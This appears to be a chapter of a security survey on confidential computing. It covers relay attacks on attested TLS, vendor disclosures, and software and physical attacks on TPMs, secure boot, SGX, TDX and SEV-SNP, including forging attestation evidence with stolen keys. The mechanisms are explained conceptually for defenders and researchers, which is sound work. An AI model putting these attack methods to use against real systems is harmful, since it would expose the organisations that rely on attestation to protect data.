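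They now recommend finishing the handshake first. The client then asks for evidence. Both sides calculate a value from the finished connection's secrets, and the server puts it in the evidence's report data field. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different secrets, one to the hospital and one to the genuine machine. If, for example, the hospital's connection gives the value 5C1 and the other gives 9F4, the genuine machine's evidence contains 9F4 and the hospital rejects it because the values don't match. This works even if the attacker has stolen the certificate's private key, because having the key doesn't change either value.

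The connection is already open when this check runs, so the client must hold back its data until the check succeeds. But the client can also request new evidence at any time, which long connections need. Sardar is an author of the draft standard for this method, and its formal analysis was still under way in April 2026. Others had reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. Flashbots' *Attested TLS Protocol Redesign for Scale and Performance* describes an initial switch from Edgeless Systems' certificate-based design to one that ties evidence to the session.

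TLSLatch, a system by Gu, Chen and colleagues, instead uses the hardware to attest that the server's $g^y$ for this connection came from inside the protected virtual machine. An attacker can copy $g^y$ but doesn't know $y$, so it cannot read what the client sends. TLSLatch holds back the client's traffic until the check succeeds and needs no changes to the application or its TLS software.

### Disclosures and fixes

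Sardar and colleagues first notified a vendor on 7 October 2025 and the Internet Engineering Task Force in January 2026. Cocos AI publicly acknowledged the problem on 27 February 2026, and CVE-2026-33697 followed on 26 March. That CVE entry covers only Cocos AI, but other products have the same weakness. The scores below use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10.

| Product | Published advisories | Latest status |
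|---|---|---|
| Cocos AI | Relay attack in March (7.8, or 7.5 in the CVE entry); two more flaws in August (9.1 each) | The relay flaw affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 |
| Contrast | Relay attack in July (7.4); a separate critical flaw in August | Since version 1.16, users can restrict it to listed machines |
| Privasys | Seven in September (6.3 to 7.4) | Has retired the old method and attests after the handshake |
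| Meta's Private Processing | None in the researchers' list | Revised to design 6 |

Cocos AI had no patch when NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail* appeared. The vulnerability listing *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) cites a later analysis and lists only versions before 0.9.0 as affected. The August flaws were in the code that checks the evidence. On AMD machines, Cocos AI could accept evidence with an empty report data field, which left nothing to tie the evidence to the connection.

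In their September 2026 draft, Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta's system as vulnerable. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system, which processes WhatsApp messages, in 2025, but it did not use formal methods and did not find the relay attack. The engineers behind the draft standard withdrew it in July 2026, shortly after the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, archived its trial implementation.

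### How serious is the flaw?

SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) is an example of the press coverage. In reply, Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that the researchers broke one protocol design, and that the hardware and remote attestation itself still work. Van Lare is an executive at Anjuna, which sells a competing design.

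The attack described in the CVE entry is narrower than the headlines suggest, because the attacker must first extract the private TLS key, either through physical access to the server or through a side channel (a leak through timing or other indirect signs). OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) rates the attack as highly complex and requiring local access to the machine. Miladinovic and colleagues say their protocol is secure as long as the key stays inside the TEE, but concede that its security depends entirely on that assumption.

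Sardar and colleagues say that these designs fail even without physical access. They are clearly right about designs that rely on a nonce alone, because the attacker doesn't need to steal anything. For designs that include the public key, it depends on how the key might leak. A bug in the hospital's own program or a weak random number generator could expose it. Someone outside the virtual machine may also have a copy if the owner supplied the key from elsewhere. Sakurai excludes such bugs because a TEE doesn't promise to prevent them, and concludes that only a physical attack could leak the key. This is a reasonable way to assign blame, but a hospital whose program has such a bug is still exposed.

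Sardar and colleagues also call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, and they point out that the CVE's score of 7.5 is higher than that of any hardware attack on their list. The comparison is weak evidence because not every serious attack has a score. Chuang and colleagues used TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access and has no CVE or score, to steal keys that can forge evidence.

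Van Lare instead proposes checking each machine first and sending a secret only to those that pass. The machines then use that secret to authenticate their connections. But the secret has to reach the right machine, so its delivery needs the same protection against relaying. Van Lare also says that a diverted connection would fail because the impostor could not attest. This is true if the impostor is an ordinary computer, but in a diversion attack it is a genuine TEE running the approved software, so it can attest.

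### Proving whose machine it is

Attesting after the handshake shows that the machine at the other end produced the evidence, but not who owns that machine or who can open its case. This limitation became more pressing in 2025, when TEE.fail and Battering RAM showed that someone with physical access could steal secrets from current TEEs.

Before version 1.16, Contrast accepted correct evidence from any machine in the world. OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) explains that an attacker who could intercept the network traffic and forge reports from a single TEE machine could therefore impersonate any Contrast service.

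The remedy is to check the machine's chip identifier against a list of permitted machines. The identifier is in the evidence on AMD and in the accompanying certificate on Intel. An empty list permits every machine, so upgrading does not protect a user who leaves it blank. Edgeless Systems' *The manifest* also warns users to read each identifier while physically at the machine. A user who requests it over the network may receive the identifier of an attacker's machine through another cuckoo attack.

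Few cloud customers can visit the data centre, so somebody else has to vouch for the machine. Sakurai compares several ways of doing this.

A report signed with AMD's versioned loaded endorsement key (VLEK) shows which cloud company's machine produced it. The key works only on AMD's SEV-SNP. AMD intends it for cloud companies, so a bank with its own servers probably couldn't get one.

With Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, the owner of a machine signs a certificate containing the machine's unique identifier. The verifier compares that identifier with the one in Intel's certificate for the machine. Any organisation should be able to issue these endorsements, but they cover only SGX and TDX.

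**TPM-based proofs.** In Data Center Execution Assurance, the TEE's evidence authenticates the attestation key of a virtual TPM on the same host, and the cloud company certifies that TPM's endorsement key. Some versions add a quote from the server's physical TPM. Producing a quote takes about 300 milliseconds on the virtual TPM and 550 on the physical one. Using a TPM also adds its flaws and another party to trust. In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) asks who holds the seed behind the virtual TPM's endorsement key in Microsoft's cloud, and who signs that key.

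**TEE Anchor**, Sakurai's own proposal, resembles Intel's but covers SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP and Arm CCA. The organisation that runs a machine reads its chip identifier from a report or the maker's certificate, then signs its own certificate containing that identifier. The hospital checks the hardware evidence as usual, then checks that the chip identifier matches the one in the organisation's certificate. Every firmware update changes the attestation key but not the chip identifier, so the organisation needs to certify each machine only once. An attestation key stolen from another machine fails the identifier check because the maker's certificate links the key to that machine's identifier.

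Sakurai ran each operation at least 200 times:

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Certify a machine, once | 5.7 to 7.1 ms |
| Extra check on TDX evidence | 5.2 ms (36% more than the ordinary check) |
| Extra check on SGX evidence, using Microsoft's remote verifier | 5.5 ms (4.5% more) |
| Also check for revoked certificates | under 1 ms more |

These times exclude producing the evidence and sending it across the network, which take much longer, so the extra check is a small part of the total time.

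Sakurai argues that TEE Anchor also prevents relay attacks, because stealing the TLS key would require physical access to a guarded machine. This argument holds only if no bug leaks the key. If the hospital's program leaks it, an attacker can relay evidence from the hospital's own server, and the chip identifier will still be correct.

Every one of these methods adds somebody to trust, or gives an existing party another job:

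| Method | Whose word the hospital relies on |
|---|---|
| List of permitted chips | Whoever read the identifiers at the machines |
| AMD's provider key | The cloud company, and AMD's records of which company has which key |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | The machine's owner |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud company and whoever makes or runs the TPM |
| TEE Anchor | The organisation that signed the certificate |

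The Proof of Cloud Alliance spreads this trust among several organisations. Its members keep a shared public register of which chip is at which site, and adding a machine requires a majority vote. Members may also have to inspect the machine in person, which makes registration slow and expensive. TEE Anchor avoids that work by letting one organisation decide alone.

With an ownership certificate, the hospital relies on the cloud company to protect its signing key and keep accurate records, as well as to guard its buildings. If the company sells an old server and forgets to revoke the certificate, the buyer can attach whatever they like to the memory of a machine that still passes every check.

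## How have roots of trust been broken by software alone?

The attackers in this chapter only ran software on the computer and never opened its case, though some controlled its hypervisor or start-up firmware. They succeeded because the designers had made false assumptions about the root of trust.

Recovery depends on whether the attacker obtained a key. If the flaw is in code and no secret has leaked, the maker can correct the code, and a verifier that requires the corrected version can trust the machine again. If a key was stolen, the thief can keep signing with it on any computer, even after every genuine machine is patched. The key must be replaced, and every verifier has to stop accepting the old one.

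### Start-up code that an attacker could rewrite

On many older PCs, the first block of firmware measured itself. In *BIOS Chronomancy*, Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues (2013) examined a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop that kept this block in rewritable flash memory with the rest of the firmware. They altered the block with a patch of only 51 bytes, making it send the TPM a stored copy of the genuine firmware's measurement, so the TPM held and signed the expected value. In the earlier two-digit example, this firmware would report 41 whatever it contained.

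The researchers also wrote a version of the malicious code that could survive the installation of clean firmware, because it was still running and copied itself into the new image. No key had leaked, so clean firmware would have restored trust, but the owner could not rely on the infected laptop to install it.

Butterworth and colleagues proposed a timing test in which the firmware computes a checksum of itself, timed by the TPM's clock. Code that hides an alteration needs extra instructions, which take longer to run. PC makers mostly chose signature checks such as Boot Guard instead, so the security of the first block came to depend on who held the signing key.

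### Signed bootloaders with flaws

Secure boot relies on signers to approve only sound software. In July 2020 the security company Eclypsium described BootHole, a flaw in the Linux bootloader GRUB. GRUB reads its settings from an unsigned file, and an overlong entry in that file could overflow the memory set aside for it. An attacker could use this to run code before the operating system started, and GRUB's signature would still be valid because GRUB itself was unaltered.

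Most PCs accept Linux bootloaders through a Microsoft certificate, even if the owner doesn't use Linux. An attacker could therefore copy a vulnerable version of GRUB, a Linux bootloader, onto a Windows laptop. Eclypsium concluded that the flaw affected most laptops, desktops, servers and workstations.

Developers soon corrected GRUB, but each machine's firmware will keep accepting the old signed copies until its revocation list blocks them. If the updated list arrives before the new bootloader, the machine will not start. The update also stops old installation discs, backups and recovery drives from working. Space on the list is limited. Blocking the BootHole files took three certificates and about 150 hashes, which filled roughly 10 of the 32 kilobytes that a typical PC reserves for it. Red Hat's first bootloader updates for BootHole also left some machines unable to start.

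Microsoft corrected a flaw in the Windows bootloader in January 2022 but did not yet revoke the old versions, and the BlackLotus malware took advantage of this delay. Someone began selling it on criminal forums for $5,000 later that year. BlackLotus carried an old, properly signed bootloader and used the flaw to take control before Windows started. In *BlackLotus UEFI Bootkit*, a study for the security company ESET, Smolár (2023) found that the malware worked on fully updated Windows 11 machines and could turn off BitLocker and Microsoft's antivirus software. Microsoft released a way to block the old bootloaders in May 2023 but left it off by default, because it would also have stopped existing recovery media from starting.

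Protecting a machine from either flaw required both updating its bootloader and blocking the old versions, even though no signing key had leaked.

### Signing keys that got out

In 2023 extortionists broke into the Taiwanese PC maker MSI and published stolen files. In those files, the firmware security company Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 116. Anyone with a Boot Guard key can sign a malicious first block of firmware that the processor will accept. The chipset checks the signer against a hash in its fuses, which MSI cannot change after manufacture. MSI could use a new key for new models, but no update could restore this protection on computers it had already sold.

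In 2024, Binarly reported a different mistake, which it called PKfail. The firmware supplier American Megatrends had given PC makers a sample platform key for testing, with "DO NOT TRUST" in its name. Several makers shipped it anyway. The private half later appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, in a file with a four-character password. Binarly counted almost 900 affected device models, with firmware dating from 2012 to 2024.

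Since the platform key ultimately controls secure boot's lists, someone with its private half and administrator access to an affected PC can add malicious software to the allowed list. But the platform key is in rewritable storage, so a maker that still supports the model can replace the key with a firmware update.

### Private keys that attackers could calculate

*The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) described ROCA, a way to calculate private keys from the matching public keys alone. It worked on keys generated by Infineon chips, including many TPMs.

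An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and it is secure only if nobody can work out which two. Infineon's software saved time by choosing every prime according to a pattern:

$$p = kM + (65537^{a} \bmod M)$$

Here, $M$ is a fixed, publicly known number, and only $k$ and $a$ are random. In a 512-bit key, each prime has 256 bits. But $M$ is so large that $k$ has only about 37 bits and $a$ about 62, leaving 99 bits of randomness. An attacker who knows the pattern can search much faster than one who has to consider every possible prime. Nemec and colleagues estimated the worst-case cost on rented computers:

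| Key length | Processor time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97 days | $40 to $80 |
| 2,048 bits | 141 years | $20,000 to $40,000 |

An attacker can divide the work among thousands of processors to finish 141 years of processor time much sooner. The pattern is also visible in the public key, so attackers could quickly tell which keys were worth paying to break. Infineon's update fixed how the chips made new keys, but owners had to replace the keys the chips had already made.

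In TPM-Fail, which became public in November 2019, the keys were sound but the chips leaked them through timing. Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues (2020), in *TPM-FAIL*, studied a common type of signature for which the TPM picks a new secret number $k$ each time:

$$s = k^{-1}(h + rd) \bmod n$$

The signature consists of $r$ and $s$, $h$ is the hash of the message, $n$ is a public constant and $d$ is the private key. Anyone who learns $k$ for one signature can solve the equation for $d$. Intel's firmware TPM and a chip from STMicroelectronics both finished signing slightly sooner when $k$ began with zeros. The researchers timed many signatures, selected the fastest, and combined the partial information about $k$ to calculate $d$.

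An attacker running programs on a machine with Intel's TPM could recover a key in 4 to 20 minutes by measuring timing differences. An attacker on a fast network recovered a VPN server's key in about five hours. The STMicroelectronics chip also leaked timing information, despite its independent security certificate. Firmware updates removed the timing differences, but users still needed to replace any key that an attacker might already have recovered.

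Many TPM makers base their firmware on the Trusted Computing Group's reference code, so a flaw in that code can affect several products. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes one such flaw, which AMD believes affects its own firmware TPMs. An ordinary program could send a malicious command that made the TPM read beyond the intended data, possibly revealing information stored in the TPM.

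### Enclaves that leaked their attestation keys

Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues (2018), in *Foreshadow*, used software to read data from inside Intel's quoting enclave, which signs SGX evidence.

To save time, a processor often continues with later instructions before it has finished checking whether a program may read some data. If the check fails, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. Foreshadow (2018) showed that an attacker could use these traces to recover data from Intel SGX enclaves, which are protected regions of memory. The recovered data included the attestation key, which the attacker could use to sign quotes, or attestation statements, for enclaves that did not exist. SGX used an anonymous signature scheme at the time, so a verifier could not easily tell which machine's key had leaked.

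Intel's new microcode cleared the cache when the processor left an enclave. It also raised the version number from which the processor derives its keys, so updated machines could get new attestation keys and verifiers could reject the old ones.

Four years later, attestation keys leaked again from newer Intel processors. Borrello, Kogler and colleagues (2022) found in *ÆPIC Leak* that reading unused parts of the interrupt controller's registers returned leftover data from the processor's caches. The attack needed administrator access but no timing measurements, because the processor returned the data directly. The researchers extracted SGX attestation keys within seconds. Intel again had to correct the microcode and move its machines to new keys.

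*Insecure Until Proven Updated* (Buhren, Werling and Seifert, 2019) showed that an attacker could use firmware flaws in the secure processor of AMD's first EPYC server chips to extract the key that identified each chip. AMD had already fixed the flaws, but the chips still accepted the old firmware, and their keys did not depend on the firmware version. A dishonest cloud company could reinstall the old firmware, extract the key and use it to impersonate an up-to-date machine. The paper concluded that software alone could not fix this. The versioned keys in AMD's later processors are meant to prevent it.

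### A microcode check with a published key

AMD processors load microcode updates when they start, and anyone who controls the microcode can undermine every protection above it. The processor is meant to accept only updates signed by AMD, but Google researchers found a way around this check that they called EntrySign. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes their explanation at length.

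Each processor recognises AMD's public key by its hash. It then uses that key to check a signature on the hash of the update. For both hashes, AMD had used CMAC, a function designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. In simplified form, CMAC processes data block by block:

$$c_i = E_K(c_{i-1} \oplus m_i)$$

Here, $m_i$ is the next block of data, $E_K$ is encryption with the secret key $K$, and $\oplus$ combines two values bit by bit. The last $c_i$ is the result. Someone who knows $K$ can calculate every intermediate value, change the data, and then choose one more block that restores the original result. The false measurement of 70 restored the earlier two-digit register in the same way.

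Every processor needs $K$ to check an update, so extracting it from one chip exposes all the others that use it. The researchers found that $K$ on an old AMD processor was the example key published in NIST's document on CMAC. AMD had reused it from the first generation of Zen processors to at least the fourth. With this key, the researchers made new public keys with the same hash as AMD's, and the processors accepted them.

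Google reported the flaw to AMD on 25 September 2024, and AMD sent its customers a fix on 17 December. The computer maker ASUS mentioned the fix on its website in January, before the official disclosure on 3 February 2025. According to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026), the flaw affects every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5, and a complete fix requires a firmware update from the computer's maker.

AMD's private signing key had not leaked, so AMD could keep it and replace the weak hash function. But the new signature check is a microcode update, and an attacker who loaded malicious microcode first could have blocked it. So AMD also changed the secure processor's firmware to install the new check before the main cores can load anything else. AMD says a confidential virtual machine can use attestation to confirm that its host has the fix.

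### Redirecting the secure processor's memory

In 2026 researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks on SEV-SNP that exploited how AMD's secure processor reaches main memory. The attacks produced false attestation evidence or exposed a customer's memory, all without revealing AMD's keys.

SEV-SNP keeps a table in main memory that records which virtual machine owns each page, and some of the table's entries protect the table itself. The secure processor writes these entries first, when SEV-SNP starts. Its write requests travel over the Infinity Fabric, the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor and sends each request to either main memory or a device.

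The motherboard's start-up firmware sets many of the routes. AMD tells users not to trust this firmware, so the secure processor is supposed to detect bad settings. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found that the processor had not checked whether the firmware had locked the routes. Their attacker controls the hypervisor and the start-up firmware but never touches the hardware. The malicious firmware leaves the routes unlocked, and the hypervisor diverts the secure processor's writes while SEV-SNP is starting. The writes never reach the table, but the secure processor reports success. The hypervisor can then change the table freely.

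The hospital's virtual machine has a page of records that only the secure processor should be able to change. It contains the launch measurement and a setting that allows debugging. The page is encrypted, but once the table no longer protects it, nothing detects a change to the encrypted data.

Schlüter and colleagues used this in two ways, one of which was to forge attestation. They started an approved virtual machine and saved its encrypted measurement, then started an altered one and replaced its measurement with the saved copy. In every attempt, when the altered machine requested a report, the secure processor signed the approved measurement with its genuine key.

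They also switched on debugging, which lets the hypervisor ask the secure processor to decrypt the virtual machine's memory. The attacker cannot choose what the encrypted setting will decrypt to, but any change has about a 50% chance of turning debugging on. The expected number of attempts is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} \frac{j}{2^j} = 2$$

In 1,006 trials, the whole attack took an average of 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds. The hospital could check a report showing that debugging was off, send its patient records, and never learn that the cloud company had turned debugging on a moment later.

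Schlüter and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD began releasing corrected firmware that November. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026), published on 14 April, rated the flaw 5.9 out of 10. Its description mentions only some Zen 5 products, but it also lists fixes for older server processors. The researchers had tested only Zen 5 because they had no suitable motherboard for the others.

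The other three attacks also interfere with the secure processor's access to memory:

| Attack | What the attacker must control | What happens to the secure processor's requests | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Writes disappear | Zen 5 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Writes reach other parts of the chip | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reads return old data, and later writes by the main cores replace new data | Zen 4 and Zen 5 |
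| Mior | Hypervisor, start-up firmware and a plug-in device | Reads and writes go to the device | Zen 5 |

The BreakFAST attack uses the secure processor's high privileges to change chip settings that the hypervisor cannot change itself. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes privilege levels from 0, the highest, to 7. The secure processor has level 0 and the hypervisor level 7, so the chip refuses many of the hypervisor's attempts to change its settings. But the hypervisor can make a component's control registers appear at the same address as ordinary memory, then ask the secure processor to do a routine job at that address. The chip accepts the resulting write because it comes from the secure processor. The researchers used this to turn off the check that keeps plug-in devices out of confidential virtual machines. They could then forge attestation and enable debugging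 in 1 to 25 milliseconds. AMD accepted the report, and the details became public on 12 May 2026, according to the research group's page on the attack (XCA, *BreakFAST*, 2026).

Staleus exploits the processor's caches. A cache may hold newer data than main memory, so the secure processor normally checks the caches first. XCA's *Staleus* (2026) explains that the hypervisor could turn this check off, then give the secure processor old data or overwrite what the secure processor had just written. This is similar to putting an old copy back into the memory chips, but it takes only a settings change. The researchers informed AMD in September 2025, and AMD acknowledged the flaw.

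The newest of the four, Mior, appeared at a security conference in November 2026. Its researchers believed that the secure processor reads the table's entries back to check them, so dropping the writes would not work. They sent the requests to a device they controlled instead, according to XCA's *Mior* (2026). The device was a graphics card, which could return the expected values, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). Start-up finished without errors, and all 1,000 attempts succeeded. Hiding the encrypted memory from the hypervisor, one of AMD's newer defences, did not stop the attack.

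A cloud company could meet all of Mior's requirements, since it controls the firmware and already has graphics cards in its servers. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their maker, which would stop many other attackers. But SEV-SNP does not require this check, and large cloud companies often design their own motherboards.

The Hacker News reports that AMD's secure-processor firmware fix for Mior dates from 12 August 2026 and that platform firmware for server makers is planned for December. Mior is separate from Fabricked, so a hospital that had raised its minimum version after Fabricked could still have accepted a forged report until it raised the minimum again.

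None of these four attacks requires AMD to replace its signing keys, because the attacker never learns them. Corrected firmware can restore trust, as long as verifiers reject reports from older versions. For Fabricked, AMD publishes the version numbers that verifiers should require. According to AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, the company does not plan to fix a separate attack that needs physical access to the motherboard, because SEV-SNP was never meant to prevent such attacks.

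### Flaws in the main processor cores

StackWarp is one of two other recent attacks on the main cores that run the virtual machine. It exploits simultaneous multithreading, which lets two programs share one core. Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) found in *StackWarp* that a hypervisor on one half of the core could shift the stack pointer of a confidential virtual machine on the other half. A program uses the stack pointer to find its temporary data and the place to continue after finishing a function. By moving the pointer at the right moment, the researchers recovered an RSA private key, bypassed a password check for remote logins, and gained administrator privileges in two ways.

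This weakens Sakurai's argument that only a physical attack or a bug in the customer's own program could leak the TLS key. On a server with the StackWarp flaw, the hypervisor could steal such a key with software. AMD released corrected microcode in July 2025, and its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the versions that a verifier should require. Once the server is updated, the customer still has to replace any key that may already have leaked.

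Skyfall, which became public in the same week as Mior, reads data left in the processor's cache. To find data quickly, the processor predicts its location from a short hash of the address, and different addresses can have the same hash. *SKYFALL* shows that an attacker can choose an address with the same hash as the address of protected data and recover some of that data. The researchers made a virtual machine fail to start after the processor had loaded part of its saved state, and then read the state that remained. They also recovered decrypted microcode updates.

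The researchers obtained a disk encryption key from a test machine whose kernel they had changed to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to stop the virtual machine at the right instruction, which the researchers say existing tools can do. AMD's corrected microcode also dates from 12 August 2026, and AMD planned to give server makers platform firmware in November. As with StackWarp, the microcode does not protect a disk whose key an attacker already has.

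Most of these results concern AMD, but this does not show that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered both companies but dropped Intel because its checks were secret and undocumented, whereas AMD had published much of its code. They cite a review of Intel's TDX in which Google found no weakness to malicious start-up firmware but complained about the lack of specifications and source code. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel disclosed critical flaws in its TDX software in November 2026.

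### What the cases have in common

In many of these cases, the attack worked with genuine signatures. The Dell laptop's TPM signed a false measurement with its own key. BlackLotus used a bootloader that Microsoft had signed, and AMD's secure processor signed a measurement that the hypervisor had put in its memory. The meaning of these signatures depended on a flash chip, an old bootloader or the routes inside a processor, so these were in practice part of the trusted computing base, whether or not the designers had counted them.

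The possible repairs depended on which lower layers were still secure. Intel could issue new attestation keys after Foreshadow because the attack had not exposed the secret in the processor's fuses, and because the keys changed with the version number. MSI could not replace its stolen key, because the fuses identified that key as the one to accept. Fixing a key permanently in hardware prevents an attacker from replacing it, but also leaves the maker unable to replace it after a theft.

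## What can someone with physical access to the machine do?

An attacker who opens a computer's case can reach the wires that carry keys, measurements and data between its chips. The design may assume that nobody reads or tampers with this traffic, so an attack can succeed even when every chip and program works as intended. Some of the attacks below expose only the machine the attacker has opened, while others let the attacker forge evidence that a verifier anywhere will accept.

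### TPMs and security processors

When a thief switches on a stolen laptop with BitLocker's default settings, the PCRs match the expected values, so the TPM sends the disk's master key to the processor. If the TPM is a separate chip, the key usually crosses the wires between them unencrypted. Andzakovic (2019), in *Extracting BitLocker Keys from a TPM*, recovered it by recording the signals on those wires. A start-up PIN prevents this because the TPM withholds the key until someone types the PIN. A TPM 2.0 chip can also encrypt its messages to the processor, but only if the software enables this.

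Attackers can also falsify the start-up record. PCRs are reliable only if the TPM never resets without the rest of the computer, because a full restart makes the firmware measure everything again. *OSLO* (Kauer, 2007) showed that someone with access to the motherboard could reset the TPM alone. In the earlier example, the altered bootloader keeps running while the TPM's register drops from 31 to 0. The bootloader then sends the TPM the genuine measurements of 41, 17 and 58, and the register reaches the approved value of 90. The TPM will sign this value with any nonce the server sends. The TPM's reset count goes up, but an ordinary restart also raises it.

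A firmware TPM inside the processor has no exposed wires, so neither attack works on it. AMD's firmware TPM runs on the secure processor, which also signs SEV-SNP evidence. Researchers attacked that processor through its power supply. A brief, well-timed change in voltage can make a chip miscalculate. If this happens while the chip is checking a signature, it may accept firmware that AMD never signed.

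Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, used such faults on every generation of AMD server processor that then supported encrypted virtual machines. They extracted the secrets behind the chips' endorsement keys and could then calculate a valid key for any firmware version, so raising the minimum version would not have kept them out. Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023), in *faulTPM*, applied the method to AMD's firmware TPM. With two to three hours of access, an attacker could extract everything the TPM stored, including BitLocker's key. A start-up PIN helps less against this attack, because the attacker can try every PIN on another computer, without the TPM's limit on wrong guesses.

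Voltage faults require precise timing, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* judges that attacks on memory generally demand less of the attacker. The paper also describes a way to extract the secret behind the VCEK, AMD's evidence-signing key, from third-generation EPYC server processors with software alone, so physical access may not remain necessary.

### Five attacks on memory

A server's main memory sits on modules that plug into sockets, so the wiring between them and the processor is easy to reach. The processor encrypts the data it sends, but on current servers the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext, and nothing ensures that the data read back is the latest version. An attacker can therefore look for repeated ciphertexts or make the processor accept old ones.

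| Attack | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Memory | Reads or alters data | Forged evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | Once, to a memory module | DDR4 and DDR5 | Alters | Yes, for SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on the server | DDR4 | Reads | Yes, for SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | An interposer on the server | DDR4 | Both | Yes, for SEV-SNP |
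| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | An interposer on the server | DDR5 | Reads | Yes, for SGX and TDX |
| DDRop (2026) | $159 | A brief visit to fit an interposer | DDR5 | Alters | Yes, for TDX |

The newest servers use DDR5 memory, the successor to DDR4. In all five attacks, the attacker also controls the server's software, as a dishonest cloud company would.

**BadRAM** (De Meulemeester, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) needs no interposer. At start-up, the processor reads each memory module's size from a small chip on the module. The attack changes the recorded size so that the module appears larger than it is. The extra addresses have no storage of their own, so they become aliases, which lead to the same storage as real addresses. SEV-SNP's table of page owners stops the hypervisor from changing a protected page at its real address, but the hypervisor can change the page through an alias.

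The hypervisor still saw only ciphertext, but it could save ciphertext and put it back later. This let it give an altered virtual machine the launch measurement of an approved one, which Fabricked later did by a different method. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rates the flaw 5.3 out of 10 and notes that an attacker may not need to open the case. If a memory module doesn't comply with the standard, software with full privileges may be able to carry out the same attack.

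AMD responded with firmware that searches for aliases at start-up. Intel's server processors already did this, and they also marked each block of SGX memory with an extra bit so they could detect when ordinary software had written to it.

**Battering RAM** gets past the start-up search for memory aliases because its interposer creates them afterwards. KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, puts the cost at less than 50 euros. On SEV-SNP, the attack again let an altered virtual machine pass as an approved one. On SGX, it exposed data directly because all enclaves on a server share one memory encryption key. When the attacker's own enclave read a victim's memory through an alias, the processor decrypted that memory.

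Intel's engineers had foreseen this danger. In a paper Intel first published in 2021, Johnson and colleagues wrote that they could not add hardware to detect aliases between two protected addresses while the machine was running, so they relied on the start-up search.

**WireTap** is a passive attack. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University matched repeated ciphertexts to the data behind them and recovered the key that an Intel server used to sign SGX evidence. They then extended the method to DDR5 memory and TDX as TEE.fail.

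### TEE.fail: from repeated ciphertexts to a signing key

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues intercepted a server's memory traffic for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. Their main target was Intel's provisioning certification key (PCK), which certifies SGX and TDX attestation keys.

The enclave that holds the PCK picks a new secret number $k$ for each signature. As in TPM-Fail, anyone who learns $k$ for one signature can calculate the private key.

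To sign quickly, the enclave first calculates a table of intermediate results. It then works through $k$ a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to choose an entry from the table. The enclave's memory is encrypted, so the attacker cannot read the chosen entry, but choosing the same entry again produces the same ciphertext.

Suppose $k$ has only eight bits and the enclave handles two at a time. With made-up ciphertexts, the attacker might see this:

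| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of $k$ (hidden) | 11 | 01 | 11 | 00 |
| Ciphertext (visible) | D4 | 3B | D4 | 90 |

Because D4 repeats, the attacker knows that steps 1 and 3 used the same bits. The researchers also built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for every entry in the table. If 90 stands for 00, 3B for 01 and D4 for 11 in that dictionary, the attacker can read off $k$ as 11011100. A real $k$ is much longer, but the researchers recovered a key by watching a single signature.

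The researchers took a PCK from a server with Intel's highest rating, "UpToDate", which means that its firmware has all the current fixes. Its owner had nothing left to install. With the stolen key, they could forge evidence in three steps:

1. They created an attestation key in ordinary software.
2. They signed it with the PCK, as Intel's enclave would sign a genuine attestation key.
3. They wrote whatever SGX or TDX report they liked and signed it with the new attestation key.

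A forged quote passes when a verifier checks its signatures back to Intel. The forger can include any measurement, any public key and any nonce the verifier sends, and can do this on a computer with no TEE. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review on an Ethereum research forum, the researchers produced a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements that still verified as UpToDate.

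Chuang and colleagues tested the stolen key on real products. BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and handles millions of dollars a month. A dishonest operator could extract its configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The researchers also attacked dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX virtual machines. They ran an interface to a large language model with no TEE protection, and it passed both Intel's and Nvidia's checks. The Nvidia evidence was genuine but came from a GPU in a different computer.

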